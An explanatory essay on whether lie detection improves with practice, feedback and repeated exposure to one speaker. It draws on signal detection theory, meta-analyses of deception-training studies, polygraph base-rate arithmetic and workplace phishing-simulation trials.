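# Does Deception Get Easier to Detect with Repeated Interaction and Learning?

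## What does a learning detector do, and how is its progress measured?

Deception detection is the task of judging, from what people say and do, whether they are trying to make someone believe something false. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) quotes a common definition of deception by the psychologist Aldert Vrij, which includes failed attempts but excludes honest mistakes. Psychologists have run experiments on the task since at least 1941, mostly by asking people to judge strangers. Statisticians and game theorists have studied a version in which the same judge decides repeatedly and can change how it decides. Whether this repetition makes lies easier to catch depends a good deal on what is repeated and what "easier" means.

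### One round

An insurance clerk who reads theft claims is an example of a detector, which is any person, rule or program that judges whether an account is honest or deceptive. Suppose a claimant, the speaker, reports a stolen bicycle. The clerk notices cues, which are features of the account that may differ between honest and deceptive claims, such as a vague date, a missing receipt or a long pause on the telephone. Together, these cues produce some degree of suspicion. If it passes a threshold, the clerk's verdict is "deceptive"; otherwise the verdict is "honest" and the claim goes through. Months later, an investigator may find the bicycle in the claimant's garage, and that news is feedback. The clerk may then give receipts more weight and pauses less. The procedure that turns past cases into a way of judging the next claim is the clerk's update rule.

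In many laboratory experiments, people judge whether others are lying but never learn whether they were right. Wright and colleagues seated 51 adults in small groups. On each trial, one person turned over a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth, then spoke for about 20 seconds, and the others marked "Truth" or "Lie". The published procedure doesn't include telling the judges the answer. Outside the laboratory, people do get feedback, but Bond and DePaulo (2006) note in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* that people who describe how they discovered a lie rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. Their discoveries took days, weeks or even months and involved physical evidence or third parties.

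Update rules can be very simple. In *WOLF* (2025), language models play the party game Werewolf and rate each statement for honesty. The researchers use each rating to update a suspicion score for the speaker. The new score is 0.7 times the suspicion that the latest statement aroused plus 0.3 times the old score. On a scale from 0 to 1, a statement rated 0.9 for suspicion raises a speaker's score from 0.2 to 0.69. If the next statement is rated 0.1, the score falls to 0.28. A statement two turns old carries a weight of only about 6%, so this detector has a short memory. It also doesn't use feedback, and it updates only the opinion of the speaker, not how a player reads statements.

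### Many speakers, or one speaker many times

The clerk with a thousand settled claims has met many speakers and found out afterwards which of them lied. The clerk has learned what lies look like and can apply that knowledge to a new claimant. A parent who has listened to one child for ten years has learned how this child talks when nothing is wrong and which of the child's stories turned out to be true, but little of this helps with a stranger.

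People often call both of these "experience", but evidence about one is of little use for understanding the other. They also carry different risks. Someone who meets the detector only once cannot build up a record with it, but a long-term partner can. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies players who behave one way to shape an opponent's forecast and then switch. The typical experiment includes hardly any of either kind of repetition. In Bond and DePaulo's collection, the median group of judges had 41 members, each of whom heard 16 messages, each less than a minute long and from a different stranger.

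### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A measure of progress should move when the detector gets better at telling lies from truths and stay put otherwise. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for decisions under noise, supplies one. The hit rate, H, is the share of deceptive statements that the detector calls deceptive. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of honest statements that it calls deceptive. Now suppose that every statement arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the amounts for honest and for deceptive statements form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

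d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the detector is guessing.

The hit rate alone is a poor measure of progress, because a detector can raise it just by lowering its threshold. The table shows one detector's results on 100 lies and 100 truths, with d′ fixed at 1.

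| Threshold | Lies caught | Honest speakers accused | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50 | 16 | 134 |
| Middling | 69 | 31 | 138 |
| Suspicious | 84 | 50 | 134 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the detector goes from catching half the lies to catching five in six, but only because it accuses more people. The 34 extra hits come with 34 extra false alarms, so it has not become better at distinguishing lies from truths.

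The measure C = −½[z(H) + z(F)] gives the position of the threshold. A positive value means a truth bias, a tendency to call statements honest whatever the evidence. (Wright and colleagues describe the sign the other way round, but their data agree with the formula, since their judges called only 46.7% of statements true and had an average C of −0.086.) When half the statements are honest, a cruder check for truth bias is whether the detector calls more than half of them honest.

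Percentage correct misleads in a different way, because it depends on how many of the messages are lies. Two of the experiments in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* contained lies on about 25% of trials, so a participant who answered "honest" every time would have been right about 75% of the time with a d′ of zero. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of honest messages in three experiments with 568 participants in all. Accuracy rose linearly with that share, with an average correlation of 0.61. A detector's score may therefore rise from month to month only because more of the messages are honest.

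The threshold still matters, because a detector that learns that lies are rare, and so accuses less often, makes fewer errors. This counts as improvement under mathematical guarantees for learning, which limit total mistakes or regret (the excess mistakes compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight). Whether practice raises d′ itself has to be tested by experiment.

### When most accusations are wrong

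Another problem is that when lies are rare, a detector can flag far more honest people than liars. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 employees take a lie detector test and 20 of them are serious security violators. The test has an assumed accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen deceiver looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest employee nine times in ten. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8 under the bell-curve model. With the threshold set to catch 16 of the 20 violators, the test also flags about 1,600 of the 9,980 honest employees.

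About 84% of all the verdicts are correct, and yet 1,600 of the 1,616 accusations, or 99%, are false. The chance that an accused person really is deceptive follows from Bayes' theorem, with b for the share of deceivers in the population:

P(deceptive, given an accusation) = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

When b is 0.002, 1% of accusations are correct. If the same test is given unchanged to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, it catches 4,000 of the guilty and flags about 800 innocent people, so 83% of accusations are correct.

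For even half of the screening programme's accusations to be correct at the same hit rate, learning would have to cut false alarms from 1,600 to 16. That would take a d′ of about 3.8, twice what the committee assumed. The committee already thought its assumed accuracy of 0.90 was higher than polygraphs were likely to achieve in the field. Rarity also limits learning, because 10,000 rounds give the update rule only 20 examples of what the detector is supposed to recognise.

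### The ceiling on a single verdict

However much a detector learns, the behaviour in front of it sets a limit. If lies and truths are equally common, the best possible accuracy on one statement is

½(1 + TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between honest and deceptive behaviour. In words, TV is the largest gap between the probability that a deceiver's behaviour falls in some category and the probability that an honest speaker's does, over every way of drawing the category. It is 0 when deceivers behave exactly like honest speakers and 1 when the two never behave alike.

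Suppose the only cue is the pause before an answer, with these made-up frequencies:

| Pause | Honest speakers | Deceivers |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 30% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| Long | 20% | 40% |

TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the columns, or ½(0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. The ceiling is therefore ½(1 + 0.2), or 60%. A detector reaches it by judging speakers deceptive after a long pause and honest after any other. It correctly identifies 80% of honest speakers and 40% of deceivers, an average of 60%.

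No rule does better. For any observation, the detector's best verdict is the one under which that observation is more probable. Its accuracy is then half the sum of the larger of the two probabilities over all possible observations. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half their difference. The averages sum to 1 and the half-differences sum to TV, which gives the formula. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) contains the same proof for telling real data from generated data.

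The ceiling is the accuracy of a detector that already knows both columns of the table perfectly. A clerk who has seen a million settled claims but has only pauses to go on will reach 60% and improve no further. Experience with many speakers moves a detector towards the ceiling, but raising the ceiling takes more evidence, either new cues or more rounds with the same speaker. If each speaker in the example either lies twice or tells the truth twice, and the two pauses are independent, TV for the pair of pauses is 0.28 and the ceiling rises to 64%. There is no exact shortcut from the one-round distance to the distance over many rounds, but *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) gives a formula that is correct up to constant factors. The gain also depends on the speaker's consistency, and a deceiver may mix lies with truths.

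### Where untrained people start

Bond and DePaulo pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths. They excluded studies in which judges were trained, already knew the speaker, or used a polygraph or similar aid, so their figures approximate how well people detect lies before learning from feedback. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, and they called about 56% of all statements true. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but the extremes came from studies with few judgments, and Bond and DePaulo attributed the occasional high score to chance.

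Judges' average sensitivity (d′) was 0.24. At that sensitivity, the best possible threshold yields 54.79% correct, and the judges in the same samples scored 54.45%. So when lies and truths are equally common, removing the truth bias would raise accuracy by only a third of a percentage point. Shifting the threshold so that these judges caught 80% of lies would also lead them to accuse about 73% of honest speakers.

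Two comparisons in the collection are loosely related to repetition. In 21 experimental comparisons, judges with earlier exposure to the speaker scored 55.91%, against 52.26% for judges with none. Police officers, psychiatrists, auditors and others whose work exposes them to lies did no better than other people when both groups judged the same messages. Neither comparison tracks a detector over time, and the second does not show how often these professionals learned that they had been wrong.

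It is harder to say how far accuracy could rise above 54%. According to *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020), the share of lies recognised plus the share of truths recognised, minus 1, can never exceed TV. Bond and DePaulo's averages therefore put TV at 0.09 or more. We can't tell from human verdicts how much higher it is, since a judge who ignores a good cue scores as badly as one who has no good cue to use. Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared these two explanations in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* and concluded that the main limit is the weakness of the cues. If they are right, even a detector that learns perfectly what lies look like will gain rather little from watching people talk. But their conclusion applies to behaviour in experiments, where, as Bond and DePaulo point out, judges had to decide on the spot, without knowing the speaker's motives or being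 able to check the story.

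## Do people get better at catching lies with practice and feedback?

Psychologists have been trying to train people to beat 54% accuracy since the early 1980s. In the usual experiment, one group of judges receives instruction, feedback or both, a control group receives nothing, and both groups then judge the same statements. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, pooled 30 such experiments with 3,614 participants, most of them students. On average, training raised scores by about a third of the standard deviation of individual judges' scores (g = 0.331).

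### From effect sizes to percentage points

Converting g to percentage points requires that standard deviation. Judges in these experiments heard about 20 statements each. If every judge had the same 54% chance of being right each time, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of √(0.54 × 0.46 / 20), or about 11 points. A g of 0.331 would then equal nearly 4 points, raising a judge's score from 54% to about 58%. Scores on lies alone or truths alone rest on half as many statements, so their standard deviation is larger, about 15 or 16 points.

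| Training and outcome | Effect (g) | Rough gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Any training, all statements | 0.331 | 4 |
| Any training, lies only | 0.422 | 7 |
| Any training, truths only | 0.060 (not significant) | 1 |
| Accurate feedback alone, all statements | 0.189 | 2 |
| Verbal content cues, all statements | 0.653 | 7 |

These conversions are rough. Real differences in skill between judges would widen the spread and make each gain somewhat larger.

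The separate figures for lies and truths suggest that, on average, training improved judges' ability to tell the two apart and did not just make them more suspicious. Adding the gains to the untrained baseline raises the hit rate from 47% to about 54% and leaves the false alarm rate at 38% or 39%, so d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.4. But only 11 of the 30 experiments reported the two scores separately. Trained judges did significantly better on truths in six of those 11 and significantly worse in three.

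Much depends on what the trainers told people to look for. Programmes that taught signs of lying did not improve accuracy on truths (−0.050), while programmes that taught signs of honesty improved it a great deal (0.784). Some of that gain probably came from people becoming more willing to judge any statement true. Hauch and colleagues describe an experiment in which Masip and colleagues (2009) taught judges worthless cues, labelled as signs of either deception or truthfulness. The judges' verdicts shifted strongly in the direction of the label.

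This complicates the best result in the table. Verbal content cues are features of what a speaker says, such as the amount of detail, spontaneous corrections and admitted gaps in memory. Every programme that aimed at detecting truth used these cues, so their effect is hard to separate from that of a greater tendency to judge people honest. That tendency can't explain the whole result, though, because the truth-focused programmes also raised accuracy on lies, by 0.246.

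The 30 results ranged from −0.672 to 1.424, and sampling error accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (I² = 79.5%), so their average is a poor forecast for any particular course. The average may also be too high, since published experiments averaged 0.371 and unpublished ones 0.202. A statistical correction for missing studies lowered the overall average only to 0.312, but 13 experiments that an earlier, more favourable review had left out averaged 0.08.

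Including practice examples in a programme made no visible difference, with an effect of 0.341 with them and 0.354 without. Longer courses seemed to work better. Courses of 20 minutes or less had no effect on average, while those of more than an hour had an effect of 0.491, though only three experiments ran that long.

Some individual results are far better. In one experiment described in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022), experienced American police officers went from barely above chance to around 90% after eight hours of learning to interpret the details of statements. However, much of the data on that method comes from a single laboratory, and Brennen and Magnussen also raise an objection to training experiments in general. If judges have learned that lies tend to be shorter than truths, hearing 20 statements in a row soon shows them what counts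 as short in that set, but a detective with one statement has nothing to compare it with. Brennen and Magnussen therefore recommend scoring only the first verdict that each judge gives after training. The objection is serious for detectives but not for an insurance clerk who reads hundreds of similar claims, because getting used to the normal range is a legitimate part of the clerk's learning.

### Right or wrong, but not why

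The most direct test of whether people learn from experience is to tell judges only whether each verdict was right, without teaching them any cues. The benefit is weak. Across four such experiments with 693 judges, Hauch and colleagues found an average effect of 0.189 (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.357). Most of that came from one experiment by Zuckerman, Koestner and Colella (1985), which had an effect of 0.692. Without it, the average falls to 0.062, less than one percentage point, and is no longer significant. Feedback improves performance more in general, with an average effect of 0.41 across several hundred comparisons on many kinds of tasks.

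Porter, Woodworth and Birt (2000) suggested that feedback might teach judges which cues are valid, or might simply make them take more care because someone is marking their answers. Bogus feedback, in which the experimenter says "right" or "wrong" regardless of the facts, can help separate these explanations because it teaches judges nothing about cues but puts them under the same pressure. A benefit from bogus feedback would point to pressure, while a benefit from accurate feedback only would point to learning.

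Zuckerman, Koestner and Alton (1984) and Porter, McCabe and colleagues (2007) both used bogus feedback. In the later experiment, described in Dalhousie University's *Detecting deception* (2007), 150 undergraduates watched 12 people recount highly stressful personal experiences, half of which were invented. Neither accurate nor bogus feedback improved the students' accuracy. The researchers also tried to motivate some students by offering money and telling them that only a few people are good at catching liars. The highly motivated students did worse, which is some evidence against the idea that judges just need to try harder.

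Hauch and colleagues combined the results for bogus feedback from these two experiments with three tests of sham training and found an effect of 0.153, or 0.032 without one outlier. The corresponding figures for accurate feedback are 0.189 and 0.062, so the evidence doesn't show that accurate feedback works better than bogus feedback. It also barely shows that feedback helps at all, so it can't explain why feedback would help.

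The made-up example from the previous section, in which 40% of deceivers and 20% of honest speakers pause for a long time before answering, shows why learning this way would be slow. A judge who hears ten lies and ten truths, and then learns which were which, should expect four long pauses among the lies and two among the truths. But there is a 22% chance that the lies will contain no more long pauses than the truths. If the judge is also watching ten useless cues, each of which appears in 30% of all statements, then on average about two of them will appear at least two more times among the lies than among the truths. That difference is at least as large as the one expected for long pauses. Even with accurate feedback on all twenty statements, the judge will often draw the wrong conclusion about which cues are informative.

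If so, it should help to tell people which cues to track before giving them feedback. Three experiments in Hauch and colleagues' collection did this, with effects of 0.485, 0.541 and 1.495. The largest comes from Fiedler and Walka (1993), whose judges seem to have learned to find and apply the cues they had been told about. Three results this different are too few for a reliable average, and Hauch and colleagues did not calculate one.

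The experiment by Porter, Woodworth and Birt is harder to interpret, because accounts of its results don't fit together well. In it, 32 Canadian parole officers judged 12 videotaped speakers, six before training and six after, and 20 of the officers returned five weeks later to judge 12 more. Groups of students watched the same tapes, one with feedback after every verdict and another with feedback and information about cues. *The Motivational Enhancement Effect* describes both officers and students as having improved. Yet Hauch and colleagues list an effect of −1.112 for this experiment, the worst of the six that tested trained and untrained groups both before and after training. The scores are also imprecise, since each verdict was one of only six before or after training and so changed a judge's score by about 17 percentage points.

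### Years on the job

Police officers and customs inspectors get far more practice than any experiment can provide, but they are no better than other people at judging whether strangers are lying. Hauch and colleagues cite a review by Aamodt and Custer (2006) in which professionals averaged 55.5% accuracy and lay people 54.2%, a difference that was not significant. Across 13 samples, the correlation between experience and accuracy was −0.08.

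Experience and training may make people readier to call a statement deceptive without making them better at telling lies from truths. Meissner and Kassin (2002) found this pattern when they used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from bias in four studies of experienced investigators and two of training. These are only six studies, and other researchers have found no such bias.

The shift may be reasonable. An investigator who mostly questions people with something to hide will make fewer errors at work with a lower threshold for calling someone a liar, but will look biased in a laboratory where half the speakers are honest. The shift could also come from wanting to find guilt, which one of the Dalhousie researchers considered a common motive in the legal system. In either case, investigators have learned to expect lies but not to recognise them. They also seldom find out which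 of the people they judged honest had lied, which makes it harder to learn from their mistakes.

### Weak cues or poor use of them?

The lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, divides the problem in two. Judges can't observe a lie directly. They see cues, as if through a lens, and can go wrong because the cues don't track lying or because they use the cues badly. In a simplified form,

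r = R(cues) × G × R(judge)

Here r is the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the truth. R(cues) measures how well the best weighted combination of cues predicts lying, G measures how closely the judge's weights match the best ones, and R(judge) measures how consistently the judge applies those weights. Because these factors multiply, r can't exceed R(cues). The full equation has another term for anything the judge notices but the researchers did not measure.

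Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, estimated how accurately lies can be detected from the available cues. They collected 144 samples, with 9,380 speakers and 26,866 messages, in which researchers had used a statistical formula to predict deception from two or more cues. The formulas were right nearly 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same across settings, although critics of laboratory research had argued that lies would be easier to spot when the stakes and emotions were higher.

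When lies and truths are equally common and the judge calls half of the statements deceptive, an accuracy of p corresponds to a correlation of 2p − 1. The formulas' 70% is therefore a correlation of 0.40, and people's 54% is a correlation of 0.08, so people get about a fifth of what they could from the cues. Using the existing cues perfectly would raise their accuracy to 70%, while perfect cues, used as badly as people use cues now, would raise it only to 60%. By this rough estimate, poor use of the cues limits accuracy more than the weakness of the cues does, which conflicts with Hartwig and Bond's own 2011 conclusion that weak cues are the main limit.

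There is some independent evidence that people use cues to lying poorly. Santarcangelo, Cribbie and Ebesu Hubbard (2004) cite work by Zuckerman and colleagues in which the cues people associate with lying were barely correlated with the cues that accompany it. However, the cues people name may not be the ones that influence their judgments.

The 70% figure may also overstate how well the cues work. A formula scored on the same speakers it was fitted to looks more accurate than it would on new ones, especially when the sample is small, and the average sample had only 65 speakers. Brennen and Magnussen describe a simulation in which a slight bias towards publishing positive results was enough to produce the existing literature on cues even if no cue worked.

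They also discuss criteria-based content analysis, a widely used method in which an assessor checks a statement for features typical of real memories. On an optimistic estimate of its power, a threshold that catches 95% of lies also wrongly rejects 75% of true statements, and one that limits false alarms to 1% catches fewer than 9% of lies. Both pairs correspond to a d′ of about 1, or at best 69% correct when half of the statements are lies. These figures assume that a statistical rule combines the criteria in the best way. Brennen and Magnussen cite an estimate that human assessors score about 12 percentage points lower than such a rule, which leaves the assessors at 58%.

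The cues are weak and people use them poorly, and how much each problem contributes depends on how far one trusts the 70% figure. Feedback can fix only the second problem. If the cues do support an accuracy of around 65% or 70%, a detector with enough examples should be able to reach it, even if people do not.

### The same clips, judged by people and by an algorithm

In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) tested this with clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television show. In the final round, two contestants talk briefly and then secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize that averaged more than £13,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants almost always say they will split, but 46% steal.

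The researchers asked 615 people to watch 20 clips each and estimate the chance that a contestant would steal. They were right 53.5% of the time. Since about 54% of contestants split, someone who answered "split" every time would have done as well. One group of 159 people learned the contestant's actual choice after each guess, and this did not significantly improve their accuracy. However, the group that took part at the same time without feedback had only 52 people, so the study could easily have missed a gain of two points, which is about what Hauch and colleagues found for accurate feedback.

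An algorithm did learn from outcomes when Serra-Garcia and Gneezy trained it on 302 contestants, using measurements of their facial expressions, voices and words, along with their age, gender and the size of the prize. It then predicted the choices of 128 new contestants with 65.6% accuracy, better than about nine in ten of the human participants. Because these contestants were new, the accuracy can't be explained by a formula that works only on the speakers it was fitted to. But age and the size of the prize were among the most useful predictors, so the result doesn't show that the contestants' faces or voices gave them away. Compared with people learning from the clips, the algorithm also had the advantage of 302 outcomes rather than 20 and a fixed list of measured features to weigh.

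In a second experiment, everyone watched the same 20 clips, but two treatment groups also saw the algorithm's predictions for four of them. Each prediction appeared as a flag saying that the contestant was very likely to steal or very likely to split. One group (202 people) saw the flag before the clip, another (191 people) saw it after the clip but before guessing, and a control group (204 people) saw no flags. Three out of four flags were correct, but participants did not know this.

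| | No flags | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "likely to split" clips | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "likely to steal" clips | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Correct guesses, "likely to split" clips | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Correct guesses, "likely to steal" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |

Both treatment groups had the same information when they guessed, but only people who saw the flag first became significantly more accurate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute this to confirmation bias. People who see the flag first look for evidence that supports it, while those who have already formed an opinion tend to keep it. This fits with the finding that people who saw the flags afterwards mostly reported relying on their own judgement. The group that saw the flags first still averaged only about 64% accuracy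 on flagged clips, when following every flag would have given them 75%.

Advice of this kind makes people's judgments more accurate, but it may not make them better at detecting lies on their own. People who saw flags first were also about three percentage points more accurate on the clips without flags, which might reflect a little learning. But they had become more suspicious of the contestants in those clips, so the gain could come from a greater readiness to judge that someone is lying.

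### Phishing tests at work

Employers run much larger experiments on learning to detect deception. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many companies send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the mistake and how to avoid it. Security specialists call this embedded training. Staff get feedback and instruction within seconds of the error, during ordinary work, so it ought to be a favourable case for learning.

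Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied whether training helps employees spot phishing emails over 15 months at a large company. The company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. A random half saw an optional training page after a dangerous action, such as entering a password, while the other half saw nothing. Employees in the training half clicked on 3,593 emails (roughly 6.1% of those they received), compared with 3,087 (roughly 5.2%) in the other half. More of them also clicked at least twice, 801 compared with 647. In a follow-up questionnaire that only 151 employees completed, 43% of those who remembered the training page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe. Lain and colleagues suggest that a false sense of security may have made people careless.

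A trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, had slightly more favourable results for training. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023, with ten different emails and 19,789 employees. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a static page or an interactive exercise, with advice that was either general or specific to the email that had fooled them.

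Trained groups clicked less, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average. By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. The choice of email mattered much more than training, with click rates ranging from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. A control group is therefore essential, because an organisation that happens to send fakes that are easier to spot each month will see its click rate fall even if nobody has learned anything. Ho and colleagues point out that some earlier reports of success had no control group.

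Part of the explanation is that employees received little training. Only those who clicked on a fake saw the material, more than half of these sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later fake than people who had seen one but not finished it. This could mean that the exercise works or that conscientious people are more likely to finish it. The evidence against the second explanation is that people who finished a static page showed no such advantage, and each additional static page an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking again.

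Mandatory training has done no better. At UC San Diego Health, employees who had just completed their annual security course were as likely to click on a phishing email as those who had taken it many months before. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) compared lectures, lectures with interactive exercises, and no training among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Each employee then received one simulated phishing email. Training had no significant effect on clicking or on reporting the email, but the click rate was 7% for easy fakes and 15% for hard ones.

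When training does reduce clicks, its content may not be the reason. According to Ho and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) found that embedded training brought small improvements, but that employees who only received an email warning them of consequences for future failures did just as well. A reminder that phishing exists can make people more suspicious without making them better at recognising it. Click rates don't separate the two effects, because they leave out the honest messages that people wrongly avoid.

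The company that worked with Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun also tested warnings at the top of its simulated phishing emails. One third of the employees saw no warning and clicked 3,964 times. Another third saw a short warning that the email looked suspicious and clicked 1,427 times. The last third saw a warning that also listed the reasons and clicked 1,289 times, which was not significantly fewer than with the short warning. As with the game-show flags, people used a hint well when it came before they had decided. These warnings were unusually trustworthy, however, because the company attached them only to its own fakes. An ordinary email filter also flags some genuine messages, and employees who discover this may start to ignore it.

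## Does knowing one speaker for longer make their lies easier to spot?

Training courses and phishing tests present people with one unfamiliar sender after another, but a parent or business partner hears the same person for years. Many weak hints may then add up, even if no single statement gives the speaker away.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose that a speaker either always lies or always tells the truth, and that the bell curves of suspicion for lies and truths lie d′ apart. The detector adds up its suspicion over n statements. A liar's total will be higher than an honest speaker's by n × d′ on average. Random variation partly cancels out, so the spread of the totals grows only with √n. A verdict that uses all n statements therefore has a sensitivity of

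n × d′ / √n = d′√n

If half of all speakers are liars and the threshold is midway between the two peaks, an accuracy of 54% on one statement corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2. An accuracy of 90% requires a d′ of 2.56, nearly 13 times as large. Because d′ grows with the square root of the number of statements, the detector needs about 160 statements to reach 90%.

| Statements heard | Accuracy, starting from 54% | Accuracy, starting from 70% |
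|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 70% |
| 6 | 60% | 90% |
| 10 | 62% | 95% |
| 50 | 76% | over 99% |
| 160 | 90% | over 99% |

The right-hand column is based on the accuracy of Hartwig and Bond's statistical formulas. A detector that used the cues as well as these formulas do would learn as much from six statements as an ordinary judge learns from 160.

The estimates in both columns are optimistic because they assume that errors in different statements are independent. Some honest people look nervous whenever they speak, and hearing more from them doesn't correct the false impression. If lasting differences between speakers account for a share ρ of the variation in suspicion, the pooled sensitivity is d′/√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which cannot exceed d′/√ρ. If ρ is 10%, even an unlimited number of statements gives no more sensitivity than ten independent ones, and the ordinary judge's accuracy levels off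 at 62%.

A detector also has to remember what it has heard. The suspicion score in the *WOLF* experiment discounts earlier statements so quickly that, however long the game lasts, it is never more informative than a plain average of about two statements, even if the errors are independent.

### A speaker who seldom lies

Few people lie every time they speak. If a speaker tells k lies in n statements, only those k raise the total, but all n add noise. The pooled signal shrinks to

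k × d′ / √n

For k lies in n statements, the signal is kd′/√n, which equals one standard deviation when k = √n/d′. With a d′ of 0.2, that takes 50 lies in 100 statements, about 160 in 1,000 or 500 in 10,000. A longer relationship therefore allows more lies before the signal reaches this level, although they make up a smaller share of what the speaker says. Even at this level, a detector choosing between such a speaker and a completely honest one would be right only 69% of the time. Someone who spends years earning trust and lies once in 10,000 statements produces a signal of 0.002 standard deviations.

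If a speaker lies at a constant rate, the detector will eventually notice, but it may take a very long time. When 10% of statements are lies, the signal is a tenth as strong, so the detector needs a hundred times as many statements, or about 16,000, to reach 90% accuracy. Even then, it learns only that the speaker sometimes lies, not which statements are lies. If 5% of statements are lies, and the detector flags 54% of the lies and 46% of the truths, only about 6% of the flagged statements will be lies.

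With cues this weak, a detector can do little better than add up the suspicion from each statement. This method works poorly when lies are rare but conspicuous. Suppose that one statement in 100 is a lie and d′ is 4. The pooled signal is only 0.4, but the lie will typically be 4 standard deviations more suspicious than the average truth, while the most suspicious of the 99 truths will be only about 2.5 above that average. The detector should then look for a single statement that stands out.

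The calculation also assumes that the detector never finds out whether any statement was true. Even a little feedback makes a large difference. Checking a random 1% of the 10,000 statements would give a more than 99% chance of exposing at least one of the 500 lies.

Without such checks, it can be reasonable to trust someone familiar almost without question. Suppose a husband or wife lies in one statement out of 20 and d′ is 0.2. To make as few errors as possible, the other partner should call a statement a lie only if it is nearly 15 standard deviations more suspicious than the average truth, which in practice means never. A partner who believes everything will be right 95% of the time but catch no lies. This policy makes sense only if missing a lie is no worse than making a false accusation. People also have a less rational motive for believing those close to them, since a false story can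 be more pleasant than the truth.

### Learning what is normal for one person

Familiarity can also help a detector interpret a single statement. A stranger may mistake a nervous manner for a sign of lying, but someone who knows that the speaker is always nervous can discount it. *Mentira* (Matias, Leime and colleagues, 2015), a Brazilian review of research on lying, advises detectors to learn how a person behaves when telling the truth and compare doubtful statements with that baseline.

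In the bell-curve model, a perfect baseline removes the lasting differences between speakers and leaves only the variation from one statement to the next. This raises sensitivity to a single statement from d′ to d′/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of all variation that comes from lasting differences. Even if that share is half, accuracy rises only from 54% to just under 56%.

Bond and DePaulo found a larger gap, of nearly four percentage points, between judges with and without earlier exposure to the speaker. A baseline could explain all of it only if lasting differences made up about 85% of the variation. Either the judges learned something more from exposure, such as how this particular speaker lies, or chance widened the gap.

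A baseline is useful only if the statements in it were true. Someone who has lied since the first meeting will look normal when lying. Adding up suspicion across statements might still expose such a person, because every statement adds evidence. A baseline is more useful against a speaker who usually tells the truth, but the listener has to detect each lie from a single statement.

### Feedback on a single speaker

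In a Brazilian experiment, Quinta and Coelho (2009) tested whether people can learn to detect one person's lies. As Matias and colleagues describe it, the detector asked the speaker a question, the speaker gave a true or false answer, and the detector judged it. The experimenter then said whether the judgment was right. The two sat face to face and repeated this cycle many times, so the detector had both long exposure to one speaker and feedback after every judgment. Costa and Gallo (2020), in *O comportamento verbal e não verbal na detecção da mentira*, report that all the detectors improved, with accuracy reaching up to 100% within a single session.

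This result is striking because feedback in experiments with many different speakers improves accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. But the detectors' performance was unstable, and the evidence on whether they could apply what they had learned to other speakers was inconclusive. Independent measurements of the speakers' behaviour also showed no consistent differences between truths and lies, although participants' reports afterwards suggested there were some.

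It is therefore unclear what the detectors had learned. They may have noticed something that the researchers did not measure. Or, if the speakers chose when to lie, the detectors may have learned to predict when the next lie would come rather than to recognise it when they heard it. People who try to mix truths and lies at random tend to alternate too regularly, and a detector who hears the correct answer after every round could exploit that habit. Such knowledge would be of little use with another speaker, and it would stop helping once the first speaker changed the pattern. The speakers were also getting practice, and Quinta and Coelho called for experiments that separate the detector's learning from the speaker's.

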